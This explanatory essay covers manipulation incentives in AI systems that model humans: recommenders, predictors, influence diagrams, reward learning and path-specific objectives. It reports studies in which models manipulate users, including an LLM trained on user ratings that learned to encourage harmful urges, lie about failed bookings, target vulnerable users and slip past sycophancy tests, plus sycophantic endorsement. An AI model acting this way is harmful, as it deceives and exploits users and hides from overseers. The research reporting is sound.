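# Manipulation capability and manipulation incentive in AI systems that model humans

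## What it means for a system to model, influence and manipulate people

Manipulation is influence that changes a person's beliefs, preferences or choices by bypassing or exploiting weaknesses in their reasoning, often covertly. Philosophers still dispute the definition, and most of them have had human manipulators in mind. The concept is relevant to AI because many AI systems contain a human model, a learned representation that predicts what people will believe, want or do. A recommender system, which chooses the posts or videos a user sees next, predicts clicks and viewing. A language model trained on human writing learns a good deal about how people argue and what moves them. Such a system may have its own incentive to change what people want, or it may have no such incentive and only supply predictions that someone else uses to manipulate them.

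### One viewer, two systems

Suppose a video platform earns its money from hours watched, and its engineers train a recommender to maximise watch time over several months. Some sequences of videos happen to give users a taste for long serial shows. Those users watch more, so training strengthens whatever produced the sequences, even though nobody at the company asked for users' tastes to change. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) similarly points out that a recommender optimised for engagement could do best by nudging users into a lengthy series and relying on the sunk cost fallacy, the tendency to carry on with something because of the time already put into it.

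Suppose the company uses a forecaster instead. The forecaster returns accurate probabilities, and nothing in its training depended on watch time. An analyst writes a short program that uses it to estimate how likely a particular viewer is to watch three hours a day in March if the platform shows her a certain sequence of videos in January. The program repeats this for ten thousand other sequences, and the platform shows her the one with the highest probability. She sees the same videos as before and ends up with the same new taste.

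Both arrangements need a goal that is served by changing the viewer, a model of humans, a search over possible actions, and a channel through which the chosen action reaches her. They differ in where these parts are located.

| Part | Recommender | Forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Watch time, its score in training | None; the company has the goal |
| Human model | Implicit in what it learned | Explicit in its answers |
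| Search over actions | Done mostly by training | None; the analyst's program does it |
| Channel to the viewer | The feed, which it fills | None; the company fills the feed |

People tend to overlook the search because it need not look like deliberation. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) contrasts a chess program that works through a tree of moves with a neural network that proposes a move at once because it absorbed its planning during training. The recommender resembles the network. The paper also names three pillars of agency: intelligence, affordances (the range of actions open to a system) and goal-directedness. A human model belongs to intelligence and a channel is an affordance, so the two breakdowns nearly match. However, the paper treats planning as a kind of reasoning, and therefore as part of intelligence. For manipulation,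 it is useful to count search separately, because a loop of ordinary code can add it to a system that has none.

The same act can support or exploit a person depending only on the AI system's goal. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) describes an AI agent that prompts someone to stand up. The prompt supports the person if their vital signs suggest a health risk, but it may be exploitative if the agent sends it mainly to satisfy an insurer's compliance rule.

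The same division of parts was at issue in a dispute about Facebook. In May 2017 an Australian newspaper reported that a leaked Facebook document described how advertisers could target teenagers at moments when they felt "worthless" or "insecure". Facebook answered that the research helped marketers understand how people express themselves and was not used to target advertisements. In effect, the company said that it had a human model but no plan to use it. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) discuss the case in *Online Manipulation* and note that Facebook did not deny that its insights could be used to influence vulnerable users. Facebook also owned the channel, and its advertisers would have supplied the goals.

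### Agents, predictors, planners and operators

An agent observes its environment and acts in it to achieve goals. The recommender is a limited example. A predictor, such as the forecaster, returns probabilities for statements and selects no actions. A planner compares possible actions by their predicted results and picks one. It can be a person or a program, and in the example it is the analyst's loop. The operator is the person or organisation that deploys a system and decides what it is for. In both arrangements, the operator is the platform company.

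Scientist AI, a proposal from the research organisation LawZero, is built around a predictor trained to have no stake in its answers. Ordinary code, which engineers call a scaffold, sends the predictor queries and uses the answers. In the design that *AI Safety* (2026) describes, the scaffold receives the assigned goal, develops a plan and proposes actions, while the predictor only forecasts what those actions would do. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) bases the design on the difference between predicting what agents do and being an agent, since a good predictor can forecast a swindler's next move without swindling anybody.

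The difference holds for the predictor alone, and its proponents do not claim more. The 2026 paper's safety argument does not cover people who deliberately deploy an honest predictor in harmful ways. The 2025 paper explains that such people need only ask the predictor how to reach a goal, carry out the answer, feed back what happened, and ask again. The predictor, planner and channel then form an agent together, although the predictor itself has not changed.

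### Persuasion, coercion and true statements

Susser and colleagues use "influence" as a neutral term and classify its forms by how they affect a person's power to decide. Their running example is a car dealer who would like her sales staff to work late. She can argue that summer customers shop in the evening, or she can offer overtime pay. Both are persuasion, because the staff see what she is doing and remain free to refuse. Threatening to sack them is coercion, because it leaves them only one acceptable option, though they still know exactly why they are staying. Manipulation acts on the person's decision-making itself, in a way the person does not notice or does not understand.

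On this account, influence is manipulation because it is hidden, however good the resulting decision is. Friends who openly tempt someone with martinis when he ought not to drink have not manipulated him, even if he gives in. But if they post articles about alcohol and weight gain where they know he will see them, without telling him why, they have manipulated him into a decision he himself thinks is better.

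Deception, meaning the planting of false beliefs, is one way to manipulate people, but manipulation does not require it. Carroll and colleagues give the example of telling someone about real, recent plane crashes to keep that person off a flight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) cites a milder example from surgery, with evidence that patients choose an operation more readily when they hear of a 90% survival rate than of a 10% fatality rate, though the two figures carry the same information. Philosophers have reached no consensus on whether it is manipulative in such cases to pick the figure that gets the patient to agree. These cases matter a great deal for predictors, because every answer the forecaster gives may be true, and every message the company then selects may be true as well. The forecaster's honesty towards the operator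 does not extend to the person the operator wants to influence.

A well-known difficulty for the hidden-influence account is that people also call guilt trips, nagging and peer pressure manipulation, though these are hard to miss. Susser and colleagues reply that such cases are not manipulation. If the target cannot resist open pressure, it is coercion, and if the target can resist but gives in, they have been moved by bad reasons. This position is consistent, but it excludes a large part of what the word ordinarily covers. Other accounts define manipulation as trickery or as a form of pressure, and some philosophers doubt that any single definition will do. It is therefore safer to say that manipulation is often covert than that it always is.

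The meaning of "persuasion" also varies across the AI literature. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) contrasts manipulation with "rational persuasion", which relies on honest argument. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, uses "persuasion" for any influence directed at belief or behaviour and counts manipulation as a harmful subset. A result about "persuasion" may therefore concern honest argument, manipulation or a mixture.

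### What a system without goals can and cannot do

Two further conditions in Susser and colleagues' account raise problems when the manipulator may be a machine. First, someone must intend the influence to be hidden, so influence concealed by nature or accident does not count. Second, the influence must affect the target's decision-making. "Manipulate" is a success word, like "deceive" and unlike "lie", so a failed attempt is not manipulation. Because outsiders can rarely establish such effects, Susser and colleagues mostly examine manipulative practices, which are strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation.

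The forecaster arrangement fits this account easily, because the company is the manipulator and the forecaster is its instrument. The recommender is harder to fit, because its engineers wanted watch time and may not have known that tastes were shifting.

Carroll and colleagues ask when an AI system manipulates people even though its designers never meant it to. They set aside cases where people use AI to manipulate others, which earlier work had covered. They describe unintended manipulation along four axes.

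- **Incentive:** the behaviour raises the reward the system receives in training.
- **Intent:** one can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. This makes no claim about a mind, and it separates a systematic pattern from a fluke.
- **Covertness:** the person is unaware, to some degree, of how the system is trying to change them.
- **Harm:** on one reading, the person would have been better off had the system not acted.

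Incentives, intent, covertness and harm are all hard to use as criteria for manipulation. An incentive does not guarantee manipulation, since a poorly trained system may never find the behaviour that would be rewarded. Manipulation does not require an incentive either, because a randomly initialised system could, with minute probability, manipulate someone by chance. Including intent in the definition would exclude accidents, but there is no agreed way to measure it. Covertness seems to Carroll and colleagues to be a prerequisite, but most users know almost nothing about the systems they use, and it is unclear which kind of ignorance should count. Judging harm depends on contested values, and so do legal definitions based on harm.

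On these axes, the forecaster has no incentive to influence the viewer as long as its training rewards accuracy on existing data and ignores the later effects of its answers. It also has no intent, because it doesn't compare possible answers by their effects. The analyst's loop does have intent in Carroll and colleagues' sense, because it plans how each sequence of videos will affect an objective. Covertness and harm describe what happens to the viewer, so even a system without goals, such as the forecaster, can contribute to both. The viewer may not know that anyone forecast her behaviour, and she may be worse off because of the forecast.

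Removing the reward for influence does not prevent manipulation if the system learned by imitating people. Novels and internet posts are full of manipulation, and a language model can reproduce it even when nothing in its objective favours doing so. For this reason, Carroll and colleagues insist on examining the whole training setup, not only the objective. A predictor that reports how a manipulative person would answer is working as intended, which is different from a model answering as that person would, even if both learned from the same text.

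Influence can also occur without a manipulator. Bengio and colleagues raise the possibility in their 2025 paper that a published election forecast may change how people vote. If nobody chose the forecast for that effect, the influence does not count as manipulation under Susser and colleagues' intention condition.

### When a changed preference is a bad thing

People's preferences change constantly, and much of the change is welcome. Children develop new preferences as they grow up, students come to enjoy subjects they once dreaded, and some people go into therapy to lose certain desires. A good AI tutor would also change its pupils' attitudes to mathematics.

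Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, show how hard it is to distinguish good changes in people's preferences from bad ones. In their example, Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for junk food. Later, she asks it to forget that and order fast food. People do change their minds, so perhaps it should comply. But suppose training had rewarded the assistant for Alice's future satisfaction, and it had learned to soothe her health worries because this satisfied her more than encouraging good habits. Alice would end up content and approve of how she got there, but her earlier self would have been horrified.

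A person's later approval cannot settle whether an influence was acceptable, because the influence may have produced that approval. Always deferring to the person's earlier preferences doesn't work either. A therapy chatbot that kept to what a client endorsed on the first day could go on encouraging unhealthy patterns of thought that the client would otherwise have come to question.

Influence is easier to define than bad influence. The 2024 paper defines it relative to how a person's preferences would have evolved without the system. For a recommender, however, "without the system" could mean a random feed, a chronological one, a competitor's product or no platform at all, and the measured influence may depend on which baseline is chosen. The preferences people would develop without the system aren't necessarily good either, since people sometimes drift into polarised views on their own.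 The mathematical structure of a case also doesn't show whether a change is legitimate. In another of the paper's examples, a system can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist who then wants conspiracy content. Carroll and colleagues observe that the same mathematics could describe a different story in which the influence looks desirable.

Whether a preference change was manipulated depends mostly on whether the person could see the influence, weigh it and refuse it. Asking people beforehand how they would like to change, and afterwards whether they approve, helps somewhat, but platforms have an obvious conflict of interest in acting on the answers.

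### Capability, incentive and tendency

"How manipulative is this system?" can be a question about capability, incentive or tendency, and the answer can differ for each. Capability is how well a system, or someone using it, could change people's choices if they tried. A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so would raise its score on the objective it pursues or was trained on. Tendency, which many evaluations call propensity, is how often the system uses manipulative means in practice.

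Capability and incentive interact. Carroll and colleagues argued in 2023 that a system with little power over people will rarely have an incentive to change them, because the gain would not justify the effort, whereas a system that can influence them with little effort often will. Akbulut and colleagues, working with 10,101 participants, found that how often a model used manipulative cues did not consistently predict whether people changed their beliefs or behaviour. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) reports tests in six environments where AI agents interact. Manipulative behaviour varied with the task and the incentives, so a model's tendency to manipulate does not seem to be fixed.

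The forecaster is an extreme case. It sends no messages to viewers, so a test that counted manipulative messages would find none. Its capability appears only when the tester attaches a planner and a channel, as the company did.

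## How a goal gives a system a reason to change what people want

The video platform's recommender had an incentive to change users' tastes because doing so raised watch time. Designers can often spot this kind of incentive before they train a system, by drawing a diagram of what affects what.

### Reading an incentive off a diagram

A causal influence diagram consists of nodes joined by arrows, with no loops. One node represents the system's decision, one or more represent its utility (the score that training maximises), and the rest represent facts about the world. An arrow from one node to another means that the first directly affects the second, but an arrow into the decision shows what the system can observe before it acts. The diagram leaves out the system's inner workings, so the same analysis applies to a neural network and a hand-written program.

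*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses these diagrams to define an instrumental control incentive. Suppose a system follows an optimal policy, and a variable X alone is given the value it would have had under some decision d, while everything else follows from the decision the system actually made. If this changes the expected score, the score depends on how the system's decision affects X. In symbols, the condition is E[U(X_d)] ≠ E[U], where U is total utility and X_d is the value X would take under d, and it must hold for every optimal policy. The incentive is "instrumental" because controlling X is a means to a higher score.

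Checking this condition directly would require numbers that designers rarely have, but they can sometimes rule out the incentive from the diagram's arrows alone. Everitt and colleagues proved that a diagram with a single decision allows an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if a directed path runs from the decision, through X, to the utility. If the diagram is right and has no such path, no choice of numbers can produce the incentive. If there is a path, the incentive exists for at least some choice of numbers, though perhaps not for the ones that hold in practice.

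For a recommender, the decision is which posts to show and the utility is clicks. The posts affect clicks directly, because people click on what interests them, and indirectly, by influencing the user's later opinions. The path from posts through opinions to clicks meets the criterion, so the recommender may have an incentive to change what the user thinks. Everitt and colleagues suggest, for example, that if an emotional user's clicks are easier to predict, posts that stir strong emotions may raise the click rate.

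A recommender would get more clicks if it could choose the user's original opinions, but nothing it does now can change them. An older concept, the "intervention incentive", still applied to such variables. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) criticised it for including events that an agent cannot feasibly bring about, and so for overstating what shapes the agent's behaviour. The later criterion requires both that control over a variable would be useful and that the system has some way to exercise it.

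The diagram also suggests a fix, which is to reward the recommender for the clicks that a separate model of the user predicts instead of actual clicks. The user's later opinions then don't affect the score, so the recommender gains nothing by changing them. It still has an incentive to raise predicted clicks, so it still serves content the user would like. Everitt and colleagues say this works only if the model predicts what the original user would click on, without including the effect of posts seen earlier. Designers could train it to predict how many clicks each post would get if the platform offered that post on its own.

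This analysis depends on knowing which arrows exist, and designers may not know whether a feed changes opinions. (A pure predictor can also acquire such a path if its score depends on events that its forecasts affect.) The criterion also cannot rank incentives by strength, which requires numbers.

### When a shift in tastes pays

Suppose a recommender earns a reward of 0.6 per step by serving a user's present tastes. It can instead use one step to show content that changes those tastes. That step earns only 0.3, but the new tastes are easier to serve, so every later step earns 0.9.

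Over a horizon of H steps (the number of steps over which the system adds up its score), the system scores 0.6H if it leaves the tastes alone. If it shifts them at the start, it scores 0.3 + 0.9(H − 1), or 0.9H − 0.6. The shift gives a higher score when 0.3H is greater than 0.6, which means when the horizon is longer than two steps.

| Horizon in steps | Leave tastes alone | Shift tastes | Shift, valued by starting tastes |
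|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | at most 0.9 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 2.1 | at most 1.5 |
| 10 | 6.0 | 8.4 | at most 5.7 |

The last column values every step by the user's original tastes. If no content is worth more than 0.6 by those tastes, shifting them loses 0.3 on the first step and cannot recover it later, because the 0.9 per step is the value under the user's changed tastes. By this measure, shifting is worse than not shifting, however long the horizon.

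The same calculation shows why a system with little power over people has less reason to change them. If an attempt to shift the user's tastes succeeds with probability p, and a failed attempt leaves them unchanged, trying is worthwhile only if the horizon exceeds 1 + 1/p steps. A system that succeeds one time in ten needs a horizon of more than eleven steps.

The pattern is fairly general. Carroll and colleagues proved a version of it in 2024 for cases where a person has two possible sets of preferences, one action moves them from the first to the second, and nothing moves them back. If the best long-run average score after the change is higher than the best available without it, a long enough horizon always makes the change worthwhile. In their example, a system can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. The first push scores −100 because Bob hates it, but every later one scores 100, so the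 plan comes out ahead from the third step, as in the table.

Keeping the horizon short removes some influence, because a system cannot learn a ten-step scheme if training counts only two steps. It also removes useful long projects, such as teaching someone a difficult concept, and can encourage other kinds of influence. Clickbait, for example, gains attention now but loses trust later. A system with a one-step horizon will use it every time, while a longer horizon would discourage it by counting the lost trust. Carroll and colleagues note that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to get away from clickbait. No horizon is safe in general, and the right one depends on which kind of influence is the danger in a given product.

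### Assistants that do not know what people want

The recommender is scored on clicks, which are a poor stand-in for what users care about. Designers could instead score an assistant on how well it satisfies the person's own preferences, and leave it uncertain what those preferences are. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues formalised this in 2016 as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, now often called an assistance game.

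The game has two players, a human and a robot, who receive the same reward. The reward depends on a parameter, usually written θ, that represents the human's preferences. The human knows θ, while the robot starts with a probability for each possible value and updates these probabilities as it watches the human. The robot therefore has good reason to observe, ask questions, and take correction seriously, because the human's behaviour is evidence about the reward they share.

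In the basic game, θ is fixed before play begins. In an influence diagram of the game, arrows lead from θ to the human's actions and to the reward, but none lead from the robot's decisions to θ. By Everitt and colleagues' criterion, the robot has no incentive to control θ, because its decisions can't change θ. This corresponds to the last column of the table. The robot gains nothing by getting the viewer to say that she loves serial shows if she doesn't.

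Another possible target is the robot's own estimate of θ. The robot acts on this estimate, and perhaps it could steer it towards preferences that are easy to satisfy. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies when a system that learns its goal while pursuing it can do this. In the paper's running example, a child asks a parent which career to want, and the parent's answer determines the child's goal. Becoming a banker is worth 10 to a child who wants to be a banker, while becoming a doctor is worth only 1 to a child who wants to be a doctor.

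Suppose the child knows that its mother would say "banker" and its father "doctor". Then the child can choose its own goal by choosing whom to ask, and it will ask the mother. Armstrong and colleagues call such a learning process riggable. Now suppose both parents would give the same answer, but the child doesn't know what it is. Asking either parent reveals a fact that was already settled, so the child can't influence the answer.

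This second case meets their main condition, that the learning process be uninfluenceable. Write R for a reward function, h for the history of what the system has done and seen, and μ for a possible state of the world. The process is uninfluenceable if

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h), summed over all μ.

The system's actions can change h, and therefore its beliefs about the world, but not P(R | μ), which fixes the right goal for each possible world. The assistance game with a fixed θ has this form when the robot interprets the human's behaviour correctly, because θ is one of the facts about the world.

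A weaker condition, which Armstrong and colleagues call unriggable, only requires that the system's actions leave the expected goal unchanged. A system can meet this condition and still have a reason to change its goal. Suppose a coin flip decides whether the system plays white or black at chess, and it normally earns a point if its own side wins. Before the flip, it can choose to earn the point if the other side wins instead. This leaves the expected goal unchanged, because the goal is still equally likely to be a win for white or a win for black. But the system will make the swap because losing at chess on purpose is far easier than winning.

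Armstrong and colleagues also trained simple agents on a grid of twelve squares, with money to the north, a stethoscope to the south, a parent on either side, and a penalty of 0.1 per turn. In one version, both parents would have said "doctor", and the ordinary agent learned never to ask. Until it heard an answer, its rules counted each career as half right, so it walked straight to the money for a nominal score of 4.9. Judged by the goal its parents would have named, it scored −0.1. In the version with disagreeing parents, the agent walked to the mother for an answer that was never in doubt and ended with 9.5, when going straight to the money would have earned 9.9. These environments are tiny, but the first agent shows a recognisable failure, avoiding a question because the honest answer would be inconvenient.

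In the counterfactual remedy they tested, the agent pursues the goal people would have stated if it had followed some fixed default policy, or if nobody had switched it on, rather than the goal they do state. It can still badger people into changing their answer, but the new answer carries no information about what they would have said. On the grid, agents built this way went straight to the right square whenever the answer was predictable.

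Armstrong and colleagues concede that a process people can modify while the system runs will almost certainly be riggable. To prevent rigging, designers therefore have to settle a great deal in advance, even what "asking" and "parent" mean. A person who changes her mind is also, from the system's side, modifying the process while it runs.

In practice, preferences change. Suppose θ₁ is what the viewer wants today, θ₂ is what she wants tomorrow, and today's recommendation affects θ₂. If the assistant's score tomorrow depends on θ₂, there is again a path from its decision through her preferences to its utility. Even an assistant that is appropriately uncertain about what the viewer wants now can score better by making her easier to please later.

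### Whose preferences count

Carroll and colleagues' 2024 model represents situations in which a system's actions can change what a person wants. A Markov decision process, a standard model of sequential decisions, has states, actions, rules for how actions change the state, and one reward function. Their model instead has a reward function for each value of θ, the person's cognitive state, which includes beliefs and moods as well as preferences. The system's actions can change θ, so the same event may be worth 100 to the person at one time and −100 at another. The model's rules do not determine which valuation is right, so someone has to choose an objective that does.

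They define an objective as giving an incentive for influence if every optimal policy makes the person's θ develop differently from how it would if the system did nothing. This is broader than Everitt and colleagues' definition. It covers cases where changing the person is a means to a higher score and cases where the change is only a side effect of the highest-scoring policy.

Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives and found that each either encourages influence the person may not want or restricts the system so much that it can hardly act.

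| Objective | Whose preferences value each step | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person's at that step | Making people easier to please pays |
| Final | The person's at the end | Any influence that ends in approval counts in its favour |
| Initial | The person's at the start | Locks in old preferences and may still change the person |
| Natural shifts | Those the person would have had without the system | Cannot aim at improving on that course, and may still push people off it |
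| Constrained real-time | The person's at that step, but the system must leave their development unchanged | Often permits nothing except inaction |
| Myopic | The person's now, with a horizon of one step | Clickbait, and a less capable system |
| Privileged | One set that somebody has declared correct | Somebody has to choose it, and pursuing it may move people away from it |
| ParetoUD | All that the person could come to have, each of which must rate the system at least as good as inaction | Often permits nothing except inaction |

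Real-time scoring is roughly what a recommender trained on clicks does, since each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. Final scoring resembles reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the common method of training chat models on people's comparisons of finished answers. Final scoring leaves even more room for influence than real-time scoring. Under real-time scoring, Bob's hatred of the first push lowers the system's score by 100, but final scoring counts only what Bob wants after he is converted, so converting him is worthwhile even if the system plans just one step ahead.

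Scoring the system by Bob's initial preferences solved the problem in the worked example, but it can also give the system a reason to lock those preferences in. If Bob was already a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his preferences, the highest-scoring policy is to keep him one. If he drifted out of it by chance and wanted to be left alone, the system would score highest by pulling him back. Relearning his preferences from time to time may not help, because if the system has kept him a conspiracy theorist, he will again say that he likes being one.

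This objective does not rule out changing people either. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which Derek wants above all to be a poet, although it would not make him happy. His AI assistant can motivate him to become one. Once he is a poet, he dislikes the life, and each further step of it is worth −10 to him. If outcomes are judged by his original ambition, the assistant should still push him into that life and keep him there. The assistant gains nothing from his new preferences themselves, but they are part of the life that his old preferences rated highest. The worked example avoided this outcome only because of the assumption that the starting tastes never value anything that requires changing them.

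The last objective in the table, ParetoUD ("UD" stands for unambiguous desirability), is Carroll and colleagues' proposal. It accepts influence only if every version of the person that the system could bring about would consider the result at least as good as having no system. Among the policies that pass this test, it selects one for which no other passing policy would be better for one version of the person without being worse for another. This standard is sensible when the possible versions of a person mostly agree, as they might about learning to read. In Bob's case they disagree completely, and the only policy that passes is to do nothing.

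These toy cases show that each objective can fail, but they don't show that it usually does. They also assume that the designer knows every possible θ and how actions change it. Carroll and colleagues argue that this assumption strengthens their conclusion, because the difficulty remains even with perfect knowledge of what people would want. That seems right, since better predictions of people's preferences would not tell a designer whether Alice's assistant should follow her first request or her later one. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of this.

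### Training that ignores one path

If nobody can specify good preferences, designers may still be able to arrange for the system to gain nothing by changing what people want. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt develop this idea in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022). They call part of the world delicate if it is hard to specify a reward for it and deliberate influence on it can easily do harm, and give a person's political beliefs as an example. They call everything else robust, and the system may influence it freely.

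Training then counts only the effects of an action that do not run through the delicate part, which here is the user's preferences. The designer works out how those preferences would have developed under some default action, then gives each candidate action the score it would have earned if they had developed that way. The candidate's actual effect on the preferences therefore does not affect its score, and the diagram that describes training no longer has a path from decision through preferences to score.

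Designers can set the default course of the preferences in three ways. The most principled is to simulate what would happen under a policy they trust. They can also use a rule for how preferences tend to drift on their own, or freeze the preferences at their present value. Everitt and colleagues' earlier suggestion of rewarding predicted clicks corresponds to freezing. Farquhar and colleagues show that several other proposals, including the counterfactual goals that Armstrong and colleagues studied, fit the same scheme.

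In one example, a robot has to reach an ice-cream before it melts. The short route is worth 10 and the long route 1, but a person is standing on the short one. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short route. An agent with a path-specific objective is trained as if the person stayed on the short route, which makes that route worth nothing, so it takes the long one. If the person ends up in the river by accident, however, this agent takes the short route. It responds to changes in the delicate part of the world, here the person's position, without trying to cause them.

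This approach has two drawbacks. The first is that the well-behaved agent earns 1 instead of 10 by the ordinary score. That drop is intended, but a company that depends on the ordinary score will notice the loss. The second is that nobody observes the default course of events. Beyond a single time step, experiments of any size cannot in general identify the path-specific effect, so designers have to rely on simulation or on further assumptions about causes. The simulation would need a good model of how people's preferences change, which a manipulator would also need.

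The most important assumption is stability. Farquhar and colleagues call a delicate state stable if actions that aren't aimed at it are unlikely to damage it. Their example is a puzzle box, which opens if someone presses the right spots but survives being used as a mallet. Removing a system's incentive to change people's preferences is enough to protect them if they are stable in this sense. Otherwise, the system may still change them harmfully, even if it gains nothing by doing so. Farquhar and colleagues know of no way to prove that a state is stable.

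Farquhar and colleagues tested their path-specific method in a simulated content platform that Krueger, Maharaj and Leike built in 2020, with ten types of user and ten types of article. A recommender earned a point for each click. Users who clicked became more loyal and visited more often, and all users became slightly more interested in whatever they saw. Every ten steps, copies of the best-scoring recommenders replaced the worst, which rewarded recommenders for favouring predictable users and making them more predictable. Farquhar and colleagues let the recommender influence loyalty but treated preferences as delicate, meaning that it should have no incentive to change them. The path-specific version therefore changed the score used for selection so that it no longer rewarded shifts in preferences.

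In 100 runs of 2,000 steps, all three versions of the remedy slowed the drift in users' preferences but did not stop it. They did not meaningfully reduce accuracy, and they lengthened training by less than 15%. Even a recommender that chose articles at random caused some drift, because users in the simulation become more interested in topics they see. An accurate recommender caused more by repeatedly showing people the same topics. Krueger and colleagues' own remedy, which moves recommenders to a different group of users at every step, reduced drift at first but increased it later, apparently because it made the recommenders more accurate.

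How well this applies to real platforms depends on whether people become more interested in what they are shown. Farquhar and colleagues took that assumption from the earlier simulation and did not test it on people. If it is roughly true, removing the incentive to change users' tastes addresses only part of the change that a good recommender causes.

### What training on approval has produced

Language models raise the same problem in a different form, because companies would like to train them on users' own ratings of their answers. These ratings cost nothing to collect and track what keeps customers. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) simulated such training in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* to see what a model would learn from it.

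They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model whose developer, Meta, had already trained it to be safe. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. After each round, Williams and colleagues retrained the model on the best- and worst-rated conversations, then repeated the process until the ratings stopped rising. Nobody instructed the model to persuade or deceive anyone. The conversations came from four settings in which the researchers expected trouble:

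- In the therapy setting, users described a harmful urge, such as a wish to take drugs, and rewarded support for it. The model learned to encourage them.
- In the booking setting, the booking tool failed and users disliked hearing about it. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea anyway.
- In the advice setting, users were undecided about something harmful, such as trying smoking, and rated the model more highly later on if they had gone ahead. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more of them went ahead.
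- In the politics setting, the model learned to agree strongly with any view, however extreme.

The behaviour appeared within a few rounds, even though the starting model's behaviour outside the advice setting was almost entirely good. Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters developed it too.

Most people would not thank a chatbot for encouraging a relapse, so Williams and colleagues reran the therapy setting with a mixed population in which only some users rewarded harmful encouragement. Background descriptions portrayed these vulnerable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to identify them and encourage their harmful urges, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The researchers report that it did so even when the descriptions did not call the vulnerable users gullible.

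This kind of targeting makes the problem hard to detect. On standard tests for sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery) and toxic language, the harmful models often scored no worse than the original, and with 2% vulnerable users the difference vanished. Adding ordinary safety data, up to three quarters of the training total, improved test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. Having a second model remove harmful conversations before training worked better, but in the booking setting the model stopped lying about bookings and instead learned to talk users out of them, which is harder to catch.

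The model's written reasoning was also an unreliable guide. In it, the model almost always justified the harmful replies as serving the user's well-being, sometimes by misreading the user's situation. One could take this as a sign of intent, which Carroll and colleagues defined in 2023 as a plan for affecting some objective. Williams and colleagues are reluctant to draw that conclusion, because a model's stated reasoning may not match what produces its answer.

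The experiment used no real users, and its models were small even for 2024. It shows what such training can produce when some people reward bad advice, but it doesn't measure how common those people are. They may be rare, though the 2% result makes that possibility less reassuring. Williams and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues that found similar effects with human evaluators in lower-stakes tasks.

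The experiment also bears on the idea of keeping horizons short. Its conversations lasted one or two turns, so the models evidently did not need a long horizon to learn harmful behavior. Training over as many as ten turns was unstable and did not significantly increase harm. However, the models mostly learned to win approval from users as they already were. The therapy users, for example, wanted encouragement before the conversation began. The model gained by swaying undecided people only in the advice setting. That is closer to the worked example, but Williams and colleagues call the setup unrealistic.

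More recently, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a study published in *Science*, measured how approval-seeking answers affect the people who read them. It also compared eleven leading models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often. The Decoder describes a typical case in which someone had left rubbish hanging on a tree in a park without bins and asked whether that was wrong. The top-voted human reply explained that the lack of bins meant visitors should take their rubbish home. OpenAI's GPT-4o praised the person's intention to clean up and criticised the park.

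In an earlier preprint with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask who was in the wrong. The community had blamed the poster in every case, but the models told the poster they were not at fault in 51% of cases on average. The models also endorsed 47% of statements describing harmful or deceptive actions.

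Two preregistered experiments with 1,604 participants then tested the effect of such answers. In the first, 804 people read about a quarrel from the point of view of someone most readers had judged to be in the wrong, along with an AI reply that either flattered that person or agreed with the majority. In the second, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own for eight rounds with a chatbot that the researchers had set to be either sycophantic or not. On seven-point scales, sycophancy raised people's belief that they were in the right by about two points in the first experiment and one point in the second. It lowered their willingness to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship by 28% and 10%, respectively. In the *Science* version, which reports three experiments with 2,405 participants, Cheng and colleagues conclude that a single interaction is enough to have such an effect.

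The live experiment deserves more weight than the vignettes because people had their own relationships at stake. Its effects were clearly smaller. Both experiments measured stated intentions straight after the conversation, not whether people later apologised.

In both experiments of the preprint, participants rated the quality of the sycophantic replies about 9% higher, trusted the model more, and were more willing to use it again. Cheng and colleagues did not train any model on these ratings, but a developer who did would reward answers that made people more sure of themselves and less willing to make amends. The simulations by Williams and colleagues suggest how a model might respond.

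Influence diagrams help to distinguish two ways a flattering answer can raise its rating, which the ratings alone do not separate. The answer can raise the rating directly, because it is pleasant to read, or indirectly, by convincing the user that she was right, which makes her think better of the adviser who said so. Only the indirect route depends on the user's judgement and creates an instrumental control incentive on it. Cheng and colleagues' experiments do not separate the two. If the direct route accounts for most of the increase, a path-specific objective that ignored changes in the user's judgement would leave the flattery in place, and the user would still become more certain that she had nothing to apologise for.

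## How a predictor can be trained to have no stake in its answers

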